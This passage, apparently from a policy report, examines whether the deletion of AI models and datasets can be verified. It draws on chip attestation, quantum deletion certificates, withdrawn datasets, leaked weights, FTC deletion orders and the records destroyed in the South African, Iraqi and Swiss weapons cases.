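Unlike filling the memory, attestation can cover a period of time. Suppose a laboratory trained a model entirely on chips that encrypted all data leaving them and ran attested software that never released the key. Destroying the key would then, in principle, make every outside copy unreadable, including copies the verifier didn't know about, such as one on a memory stick. This works only if the arrangement was in place from the first day of training and the weights were never on an ordinary server in readable form.

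The verifier also has to trust everyone who could have corrupted the chip: its designer, the factory that made it, the programmers who wrote its built-in software and whoever controls the signing keys. A national regulator might accept this for a domestic chipmaker, but rival governments probably wouldn't. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors can resist foreign governments, "let alone their own", and cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

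*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful about security features in AI chips, and treats them as one of six largely independent layers of verification. It still lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges, and says that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Mathematical proofs could eventually replace some of the trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might show that a company had run an agreed unlearning procedure on a model, but it would not rule out that the company had kept a copy of the original.

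### What designs for AI agreements would check

Researchers have published several designs for checking whether states are keeping to an agreement on AI. Some include checks on what a data centre's memory holds, but the designs are mainly meant to establish what the chips are being used for.

Cankaya's design relies mostly on network taps, devices that record fingerprints of the traffic going in and out of AI servers. Filling the memory is an optional extra. It comes closer to verified deletion than the other mechanisms here, but it is meant to make hidden work harder. After the wipe the data centre would go back to work, presumably with its permitted models reloaded from storage elsewhere, so the design assumes the kind of copy that a deletion agreement would have to rule out. It also assumes that a cheat badly wants to avoid being caught, which makes occasional random checks a good deterrent.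 But someone hiding a copy of a model has to take the risk only once, and can then leave the copy unused in storage.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, discusses how a chip could show which model is in its memory. Its preferred method depends less on the chip's signing key than on questions that only a machine with the model already loaded could answer in time, because loading it would take seconds at least. This demonstrates that a model is present, but the report stresses that showing something is absent is much harder. One remedy it gives is to account for all of a resource whose total is known and finite, since whatever is in declared use can't also be in secret use. A proof of erasure applies the same reasoning to memory. The reasoning doesn't extend to copies, because nobody knows how much storage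 in the world might hold one. A footnote on controlling data calls it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied the data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a related unsolved problem, which is how to locate models and data on a system whose owner may be disguising them. The paper covers the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time, a sensible scope for overseeing the development of large models. But a treaty that required a state to destroy a model would also have to deal with ordinary storage, including memory sticks.

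### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

The exception that Broadbent and Islam found does deal with copying, and is easiest to picture with single particles of light, or photons. Each photon can carry a bit in either an upright setting (vertical or horizontal) or a diagonal one (leaning left or right). Measuring a photon in the matching setting reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the original value.

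Alice encrypts a message and sends it to Bob. The upright photons carry random bits that unlock the message when combined with a key she keeps. Diagonal photons carrying random test bits are scattered among them, and Bob doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, he measures every photon in the diagonal setting and sends Alice the results. She ignores the results for the upright photons, whose values he has now destroyed, and checks the rest against her record of the test bits. If they match, apart from a few errors she allows for noise, she has her certificate. Even if she then published the key, Bob couldn't read the message.

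If Bob instead measured every photon in the upright setting to preserve the message, he would have only a 50% chance of answering correctly for each test photon. With 20 test photons and no errors allowed, he would pass about once in a million attempts. He also can't keep a spare set, as he could with an ordinary encrypted file, because he can't copy photons whose states he doesn't know.

Companies already sell equipment that prepares and measures photons in much this way to distribute encryption keys. Storage is harder because Bob has to keep the photons' states undisturbed until he decides what to do with them. In 2021 physicists in Hefei, China, stored light in a cold crystal for an hour, but they used ordinary laser pulses instead of single photons. Encrypting a 14-gigabyte model directly would require storing more than 112 billion photons. Alice could protect only a short conventional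 key this way and send the model as an ordinary encrypted file, but the model's secrecy would then also depend on the conventional cipher.

Better storage wouldn't make the method work for existing models. The certificate covers what Alice sent to Bob, and Alice still has the original. The certificate also applies only if Bob deletes the message before he can read it. To run a model, he would first have to decrypt it, which turns the weights into ordinary bits that he can copy.

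## Can anyone show that no other copy of a dataset or model survives?

Suppose a laboratory lists 20 copies of a model and has a 99.9% chance of erasing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 are gone is $0.999^{20}$, or about 0.98. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a copy that nobody listed, perhaps on a memory stick in a drawer. The chance that the model is gone falls to 0.88. With $n$ listed copies, a chance $r$ of erasing each, and a chance $u$ that at least one unlisted copy exists, the general formula is

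$$P = r^n(1 - u)$$

Perfect erasure of the listed copies would raise the probability that no copy survives only from 0.88 to 0.90. Halving the chance that an unlisted copy exists would raise it to 0.93. A search that detects unlisted copies nine times out of ten would raise it to 0.97 if it found none. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it looking for unlisted copies.

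The two inputs aren't equally reliable. An inspector could test the 99.9% figure by taking erased drives apart, but would need to find about 3,000 blank in a row to support it with 95% confidence. The 10% figure is a guess, and the closest thing to evidence about unlisted copies comes from cases in which an owner withdrew a dataset or model and outsiders could see what was left.

### Withdrawn datasets

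In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces gathered from the web. The creators of DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, took theirs down the same year. Critics had objected to how both groups collected the images and how other people used them.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked for what remained of MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal in 2019. Anyone could still download the whole dataset from two public archives. Five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub offered models trained on it. The team also read a fifth of the papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, and found 54 uses of them in papers published in 2020. If the sample was representative, the full number was around 270.

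The team could not find the original DukeMTMC dataset anywhere, but two derived datasets with its images were still available. A verifier who searched only for the original would have wrongly reported success. The sample contained 73 uses in 2020, more than for MS-Celeb-1M. All these counts are minimums, because Peng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to find every derivative and looked mainly at published research. They would have missed a company that had quietly kept the files.

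Part of the problem was that neither group clearly told people to stop. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". Its licence forbade sharing the dataset or its derivatives, but Microsoft took down the website that held the official copy of the licence.

What a search finds also depends heavily on its method. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a later check of several withdrawn datasets, in which a search within GitHub found no machine learning projects that used them. A Google search for the same names then found four that used MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues had earlier found 21 collections of models trained on that dataset. Some may have disappeared since, but the two teams used different methods, so the drop from 21 to four is weak evidence that copies were disappearing. The later study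 also describes the withdrawn datasets as no longer publicly available on the internet, although MS-Celeb-1M was still available when the earlier team looked.

LAION-5B was harder to withdraw because it consisted of nearly six billion web links to images, with captions. The German non-profit LAION published the list, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list down, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version that omitted 2,236 links. LAION had never hosted the pictures, so taking down the list deleted none of them. People who had already downloaded the list or the pictures still had them, and LAION could only urge them to switch to the new version.

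### Leaked and released weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. Meta sent takedown requests, but there was no central server to shut down. Within days a programmer had published software that ran a compressed LLaMA on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had trained a model based on LLaMA, called Alpaca. By mid-March, a recall would have required finding the original weights, compressed versions and derived models, all held by an unknown number of people.

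Developers can also lose control of a model through their customers. In January 2024, an employee of a company with early access to models from the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of one. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help identify who leaked a file, but it can't be used to recover the file.

Both leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly. A spy who wanted to use a model would have no reason to do that, so the lack of confirmed thefts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is weak evidence that no model has been stolen secretly.

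A developer that releases weights on purpose can't recall them either, because people can run their copies offline, where the developer can't switch them off. It can change the licence, but that affects only people who obey licences. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image generators, from its page on the hosting site Hugging Face. Other users had copies, and a mirror was soon available on the same site. For a model like this, $u$ in the formula is practically 1, and the chance that the model is gone is practically zero, however carefully the developer wipes its own machines.

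### Copies made in ordinary work

A developer can also lose track of copies without any leak or dishonesty. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the software regularly saves snapshots, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. Backup systems may copy the checkpoints automatically, often to another building. The developer then loads the weights onto many machines to serve users, and may rent some of those machines from cloud companies that keep their own backups. Outside testers and business customers may have copies too.

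Many of these copies differ from the original, which makes them hard to search for. An investigator can find exact copies quickly by comparing hashes, but changing a single weight changes the hash completely. A version that has been fine-tuned or rounded to four bits per weight has a different hash but still does most of what the original did. Some fine-tuning methods save only the changes, in a small file that is useless without the original model. If an investigator finds one of those files, somebody probably has the original too.

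Models trained on another model's outputs are harder to classify. To make Alpaca, a Stanford team collected 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model and trained the smallest LLaMA on them. Alpaca contained none of OpenAI's weights but imitated some of the OpenAI model's behaviour, and it would have continued to do so even if OpenAI had destroyed every copy of its own model. Alpaca might then count as a surviving copy if the purpose of the destruction was to get rid of a capability, but not if it was to keep the exact weights from a rival.

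### What has passed as proof in law

Since 2019, regulators have ordered several companies to delete models as well as data, which US lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. These orders, and similar terms in settlements, are the closest thing to a record of what outsiders accept as evidence that a dataset or model is gone. In most cases, the main evidence is a signed statement from the company.

| Case | Who certified the deletion | Who checked | What the checker inspected |
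|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, certificate to Facebook (2017) | A director | The UK privacy regulator, afterwards | Computers, servers, documents, emails and witnesses |
| Everalbum (2021) | The company, under oath | The US regulator received the statements | The published report describes no inspection |
| Clarifai (2026) | The company | No outside check reported | No inspection reported |
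| Anthropic, settlement with authors (2025) | The company, to the authors' lawyers | The agreement names no checker | The agreement provides for no inspection |

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in the SCL group. It had bought data that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, had harvested from Facebook users and their friends through a personality quiz. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, a director, signed a certificate for Facebook stating that SCL had accounted for all this data and that it was "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage".

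The UK Information Commissioner's Office then investigated and described the results in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, enough for 50,000 copies of the 14-gigabyte model from earlier sections. Emails and interviews with former employees indicated that the company's employees had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 to find Kogan's data and delete it. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts that deleted more of it from linked databases and backups, so the first search had evidently missed some. Employees were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

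The investigators also found data that appeared to come from Kogan or SCL on servers and in various Gmail accounts. Kogan or his company had shared some of the data with another company and two universities. The ICO did not call the certificate false. It couldn't always tell whether data had come from Kogan's app, and some devices were damaged or encrypted, so even with search warrants it could not establish that the deletion had been complete. It required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies, the same kind of evidence the affair had started with. It also worried that companies founded by former staff might have kept material, according to The Register's *Brit privacy watchdog reports on political data harvests* (2018).

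As the regulator began returning seized equipment to SCL's administrators, its staff made sure, where necessary, that any data, models and derivatives on it were destroyed. This is much better evidence than a certificate, but it covers only what the regulator had managed to seize.

In November 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data and anything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The FTC's *Final Order* tried to account for unlisted copies by requiring the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom the company had shared the data. It also gave the commission access to company records and computers, though mainly to learn about the company's role and assets. To confirm the deletion, it required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but by then hardly anyone was left at the company to swear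 it. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, as the Benton Institute noted.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was still in business when the FTC ordered it in 2021 to delete photos from deactivated accounts, face embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a face) made without users' consent, and any models or algorithms developed with the data. The company had to send a sworn statement for each deletion. In its published compliance report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, covered all three deletions in one sentence, confirming that it had sent the statements on time.

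The report shows only that Paravision told the FTC it had destroyed the algorithms, though Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law firm's review of these cases, concludes that it "demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms". The company's statement may well be true, since lying would have been a crime. Paravision had also closed the app, and it reported that the technology it sold was trained on other images, so it had less reason to keep the old models. But the report doesn't show how many models there were or where the company had looked for copies. It is public only because the FTC agreed to publish it after a request from the World Privacy Forum, which had been asking for such reports for years.

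Margot Kaminski, writing in Jotwell (2025), lists later FTC model-deletion orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast, issued between 2022 and 2024. The Rite Aid order went further, requiring the company to tell third parties that had received its data to delete that data and any models trained on it. Such an instruction reaches copies outside the company, but only those the company knows about and admits to.

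The threat of deletion may also improve record-keeping. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* (2023), Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that a company that hadn't tracked its data would probably have to delete too much. Good records would make an honest company less likely to forget a copy, but they wouldn't reveal one that someone had deliberately left out.

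The FTC has since become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion remedies "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Under a July 2025 government plan, the FTC is also supposed to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

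Clarifai says it deleted the material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Clarifai had requested the photos 12 years earlier, long enough for backups and derivatives to accumulate. Without even a count of the models, an outsider cannot check whether Clarifai deleted them all.

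In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payments company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for a payment. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million users of the Korean service Kakao Pay, who had not consented to the transfer. Because the order identifies a specific model, there is no doubt about what Alipay must destroy. But Alipay is a foreign company, and the regulator can't easily search servers abroad, so it probably has to rely heavily on what Alipay reports.

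### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI developer Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it downloaded, along with any copies made from them. Anthropic has 30 days to do this from the final judgment, which the court entered on 20 July 2026, and must send written certification to the authors' lawyers. The court kept the power to enforce the terms, so the lawyers could go back to the judge with evidence of a breach, but the agreement gives them no right to carry out an inspection to find it.

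Finding every copy may have been hard even for Anthropic. The judge who first heard the case had found that "hundreds of engineers" could access the library to make copies, and that engineers did make some, as Andrews reported in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. If 200 people had access and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaving a copy somewhere the company no longer tracked, the chance of at least one stray copy would be 18%. But those engineers could also be witnesses. The British regulator learned things about Cambridge Analytica's deletion from former employees and old emails that it could not have learned from an erased disk.

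The agreement isn't designed to eliminate the information. Anthropic keeps the copies it made by scanning books, which may include some of the same titles, and the pirate libraries aren't parties to the deal. Anthropic also doesn't have to delete any models. One author asked for that, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of either pirated dataset was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Checking that statement would mean examining training records or the models themselves, rather than looking for leftover files.

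Lawyers may accept such thin evidence because these remedies are meant to stop companies from profiting from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it, a rationale Mintz quotes from former FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. A company can't openly sell a model that it has sworn it deleted, so a secret copy is worth much less to it, and the risk of a perjury charge may be enough to make it comply. Christina Lee, a legal scholar whose work Kaminski reviews, compares some of the orders to product recalls. A car recall can succeed even if a few of the cars are never returned, but if a model could help someone build a weapon, even one surviving copy would be dangerous.

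### Reasons to keep a copy

Other legal duties can require a company to keep data or models it has promised to delete. The FTC's orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum both make exceptions for material that a company must preserve under another law or a court order, and so does the Anthropic settlement. Everalbum's order handles this best, because the company had to describe in detail anything it kept, identify the legal obligation to keep it, and swear that it had deleted the material within 30 days of that obligation ending. A listed copy is much less worrying than an unlisted one, because a verifier knows where it is and can ask for access to it to be restricted.

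Courts can also block deletion on a very large scale. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversation logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order to keep new logs ended that September. Edward Lee, a law professor whom Andrews interviewed, warned that authors may find it harder to prove misuse of their work if companies delete datasets quickly. Researchers also have an interest in keeping datasets. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's argument that people need to be able to study the datasets, even discredited ones, behind systems used in everyday life.

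Investigators also end up with copies. Members of a House of Commons committee asked Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, what would happen to the Cambridge Analytica material her office still held. She replied that her staff were working out what to keep and what they could properly dispose of.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly because of uncertainty about whether models have welfare that matters. To destroy one of those models, Anthropic would have to break that commitment or persuade people that the danger justified an exception.

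## What happened when states destroyed their weapons records?

Inspectors and courts have sometimes had far more access to a state's weapons programme than any regulator has had to a company's servers. South Africa, Iraq and Switzerland all destroyed weapons records and then had to account for the destruction to outsiders. Two problems recur: copies survived in places nobody had listed, and the destroyed papers were often the best evidence of what had existed.

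### South Africa's nuclear papers

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh when its government decided in 1989 to give them up. By September 1991 workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium from the weapons and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and in October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but South Africa didn't explain what the uranium had been for, and the treaty didn't require it to.

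On 17 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of the documents of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. A week later he told Parliament that the programme had existed. According to a chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the destruction was finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. But according to the report's main text, only "most" of the classified documents had been destroyed by then, and the work was still not quite complete when inspectors arrived in April.

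No outsider oversaw the shredding of South Africa's weapons records. The president had appointed Wynand Mouton, a physics professor, as independent auditor, but Mouton largely confined himself to the return of the uranium, according to Robert Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the designs. By his account, the staff who closed the programme paid little or no attention to computers and spent little time on the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation, where the work had begun. They also rewrote some documents, removing the secret parts so the rest could be used commercially. A drawing from the weapons work ended up, unexplained, in a sales brochure for a milling machine.

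This is reasonable evidence that many of the carriers were gone, but it doesn't show that no other copy existed. The IAEA's published conclusions cover the uranium, the facilities and the weapon components, and include no finding that the design information was gone. South Africa had also barred the inspectors from investigating foreign suppliers of equipment, documents and computer codes, because the answers could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. If a supplier had kept a copy, the inspectors had little chance of finding out.

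### How the inspectors rebuilt the uranium accounts

The IAEA had a much better way to check the uranium. Natural uranium contains a small proportion of a lighter form, uranium-235. An enrichment plant separates it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called depleted uranium, with less. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount that goes in must equal the amount that comes out:

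$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W + L$$

Here $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the quantities of feed, product and waste, each $x$ is the proportion of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream, and $L$ is the uranium-235 lost in the process. If a state had hidden some of the product, the declared amounts on the right would add up to less than the amount on the left.

When the inspectors did this calculation for South Africa's two enrichment plants, neither account balanced, and both discrepancies were consistent with missing uranium. The waste was a likely cause. Waldo Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explained in a conference talk (Stumpf 1995) that the pilot plant's waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did. Because depleted uranium was worth so little, nobody had measured it accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers,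 that the product contains 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and the waste contains 900. A 5% error in measuring the waste is then 45 kilograms, nearly half the amount in the product, and an inspector can't distinguish such an error from a theft.

So the inspectors also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. They went through thousands of operating records that described the plant's daily state, including how many separating units were working and what was flowing in and out. They also had electricity consumption figures from 1980 onwards. The declared output was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and a second look at the records explained much of the original discrepancy.

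At the larger plant, which made fuel for power stations, the inspectors compared the accounting records with the operating records. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, reports that for one period the accounting records showed much less uranium-235 going to waste than the operating records did. The accountants had used inaccurate standard values, while the operators had recorded the transfers more accurately. Samples from the waste cylinders supported the operators' figures, and the correction removed most of the discrepancy.

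All this depended on old records, which safeguards agreements required states to keep for only five years. Many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). To hide a large amount of uranium, a forger would have had to make some fifteen years of production logs, transfer records and accounts agree with each other and with the contents of the cylinders. The records were convincing because different people had made them for different reasons, mostly without inspectors in mind.

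The inspectors also used information from other governments to look for places that weren't on South Africa's list. In 1992 they asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They reported no evidence that a device had been tested at the site, and in fact the test never took place. But Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed there over one of two shafts dug for a nuclear test. This was probably the building the inspectors had visited.

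At a small testing bunker near Potchefstroom, which the IAEA hadn't known about before its 1993 visits, inspectors collected a metal fragment and unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. They questioned the South Africans without revealing the result. The South Africans said staff had used the same lathes to machine the weapons uranium and the metal parts for the experiment at the bunker, which would account for the contamination. Their explanation was more credible because they didn't know what the inspectors had found and couldn't tailor their answer to it. Inspectors can't check for copied documents in the same way, because copying leaves no comparable trace on a photocopier.

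### What the inspectors could no longer check

South Africa did keep some records to show outsiders. The weapons plant had a log book for each device, covering manufacture, maintenance and destruction, and according to Kelley the staff preserved these books as tangible proof that the devices had existed. The inspectors compared the books with handwritten lists of dismantled parts and with the identification numbers on the remaining parts, and found them consistent.

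The South Africans had no such lists for the demonstration device or the early experimental ones, and no records of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the experiments. They told the inspectors they had never kept any because they considered the uranium ordinary metal. That may well be true, but an inspector in April 1993 could not tell whether the records had never existed or had been shredded in March. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that because South Africa destroyed its weapons before the IAEA arrived, the outcome depended on "circumstantial secondary data".

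The IAEA team advised South Africa to completely destroy the remaining components, photographs and drawings that could have helped someone build a weapon. It considered an item destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The last test sets the same limit as the effort-based standards for erased disks. The team also advised South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case questions arose, and then destroy it.

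The IAEA first formally concluded in 2010, seventeen years after De Klerk's speech, that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. The favourable findings of the 1990s came with a reservation. Von Baeckmann and his colleagues, who all worked on IAEA safeguards, accept that some uncertainty remains whenever a large nuclear programme is inspected for the first time.

### Project Coast

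South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, called Project Coast, which ran from 1981 to 1995. Gould and Folb write in *Project Coast*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that the programme operated through front companies and personal relationships, beyond ordinary political, military and financial controls. No international inspectors verified its closure. As the programme wound down, the military had its technical records copied onto optical discs, locked the discs away and ordered the destruction of the paper originals.

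If everyone had obeyed, the discs would have been the only copy. But in January 1997 police arrested Wouter Basson, the military doctor who had directed Project Coast, on drug charges. Investigators then recovered trunks full of the programme's documents that he had kept.

The trunks disproved the claim that no other copy existed. They came to light by luck, while police were pursuing Basson over something else. An auditor who had opened the safe and counted the discs would have learned nothing about them. The plan to move everything onto discs also gave anyone who handled the files during the copying a chance to make a second set. Finding the trunks doesn't establish whether they were the last hidden copy. Basson was an obvious person to ask about copies because he had run the programme and knew what was in the files, but he was also among those with the most to lose by answering.

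The documents proved useful in 1998, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on Project Coast. It examined military documents and questioned scientists from the programme. The commission would probably have learned much less if the only surviving records had been in a government safe. The records still have large gaps, which make it hard to say what a complete set would contain. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why Project Coast still matters* describes an archive of affidavits, memos and reports, but notes that many participants have never spoken publicly and that nobody knows the names of some of the people feared to have been harmed.

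### Iraq's secret destruction

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the work, with the IAEA responsible for nuclear matters. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept some of the banned weapons back, but claimed to have destroyed them in secret the previous summer. A briefing by UNSCOM (1998) compares what Iraq had declared with what it had retained:

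| Weapons | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

An inspector who watched Iraq destroy all 48 declared missiles could have certified the result truthfully and missed almost two-thirds of the missile force.

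Iraq claimed that nothing remained of the rest, but its secrecy had made that very hard to check. Among other things, it had destroyed its stock of the nerve agent VX, the key ingredients it had made, about 150 tonnes of other ingredients it had bought, and the related documents. Residues at a dump site can help to show that someone poured a chemical away there, but they are a poor guide to how much. Without production records, an inspector can't compare the amount destroyed with the amount made. UNMOVIC (2005), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, concludes in a review of lessons that the secret destruction prolonged verification, removed physical evidence needed for full verification, and left serious uncertainty about how much VX Iraq had produced and what had become of it.

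In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had led Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq then admitted that it had withheld important information from the start. On 20 August UNSCOM obtained a cache of documents at Haidar Farm, near Baghdad. UNSCOM (1995) reported that the documents helped it verify parts of the Iraqi account and that the disclosures as a whole saved a good deal of time.

The cache also damaged the credibility of everything Iraq had said before. UNSCOM had to withdraw earlier positive findings, and acknowledged that most of them had relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value (UNSCOM, 1999). It then put more weight on physical evidence and documents, and on checking the secret destruction of 1991 thoroughly. This was sensible, because the government had lied for four years, but Iraq had in fact destroyed some of the evidence it now needed to clear itself.

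On 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC completed *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a 173-page working document. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's central claim was therefore largely true, but a decade of inspections with exceptional powers had not been enough to confirm it.

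The nuclear inspectors came closer to a complete account. Kelley, who took part, reports that by 2003 they had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and that the Iraq Survey Group confirmed virtually all of their findings. Their advantages included a large standing team and, by then, an Iraqi government desperate to cooperate. A nuclear programme also needs big plants and scarce materials, which are harder to lose track of than a batch of chemicals or a box of papers.

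Kelley also describes how hard it was to get anyone to accept a negative result. Informants claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in unspecified graveyards. The inspectors were reluctant to dig up graves because the claim didn't fit what they knew of Iraq's technical abilities, and they had already accounted for the uranium it had imported. Critics then cited the claim as proof that the search was incomplete. According to Kelley, the United States was still pressing the inspectors in 2003 to declare some issues unsettled, and chose minor ones that nobody was ever likely to resolve. Kelley is an insider defending his colleagues' work, but the difficulty is real. Someone who doesn't want an investigation to end can always name another place to look, so a verifier needs to decide in advance what would count as enough.

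### The Swiss files

In 2004 Swiss prosecutors began investigating three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. They suspected the family of supplying parts for Libya's nuclear programme through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The files seized in the investigation included plans for nuclear weapons. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet decided to destroy the files, and the government confirmed the following year that it had done so.

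According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case*, the Swiss government destroyed about 500 gigabytes of data, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. IAEA staff supervised the shredding, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Swiss Shred Tinner Docs; Khan Talks* (2008). This is strong evidence that particular storage media no longer hold the data. The prosecutors, who had good reason to want the material back, later confirmed in the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* that none of the seized drives or forensic copies of other drives survived.

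Copies of shredded documents later turned up in the Swiss federal prosecutor's office, according to Swissinfo's *Files emerge in nuclear spy case*. The Institute for Science and International Security blames the secrecy of the operation, which made it harder to search across government departments. Officials who don't know about a destruction order can't report that they have a copy. The supervisors had checked only the documents the Swiss showed them. This happened even though a single, well-organised government controlled all the offices it needed to search.

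No Swiss search could reach copies held abroad. Switzerland had shared evidence with the IAEA, foreign advisers and many other governments. In an earlier report, the Institute for Science and International Security (2008) supposed, without direct evidence, that the United States received at least part of the files before the shredding. According to the same report, Pakistani officials realised when they heard about the designs that these must have come from their own arsenal. The state that created the information therefore presumably still had it. Investigators had also reportedly found one design on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

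The government defended the shredding as necessary for security and as an international obligation, since Switzerland isn't supposed to hold nuclear weapon designs. Critics suspected another motive. The Tinners had allegedly helped the CIA against Khan's network, and the Institute for Science and International Security maintains that the cabinet hoped the criminal case would collapse without the evidence. Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA* reports that a Swiss parliamentary panel found the files had posed no immediate danger to the country's security. Both motives could have been at work, and outsiders can't infer officials' reasons from the destruction of a file that is both dangerous and potentially embarrassing.

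Switzerland handled the surviving copies more carefully. After consulting IAEA specialists, the government replaced the sensitive passages on weapons with filler text and let the prosecutors use the rest. It kept the copies until the judgments in the case were final, then destroyed them under IAEA supervision, except for a few papers on uranium enrichment that the agency had asked to keep, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. But the prosecutors had recovered only some of the original evidence, and the rest was permanently lost.

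### Destroying information while keeping the evidence

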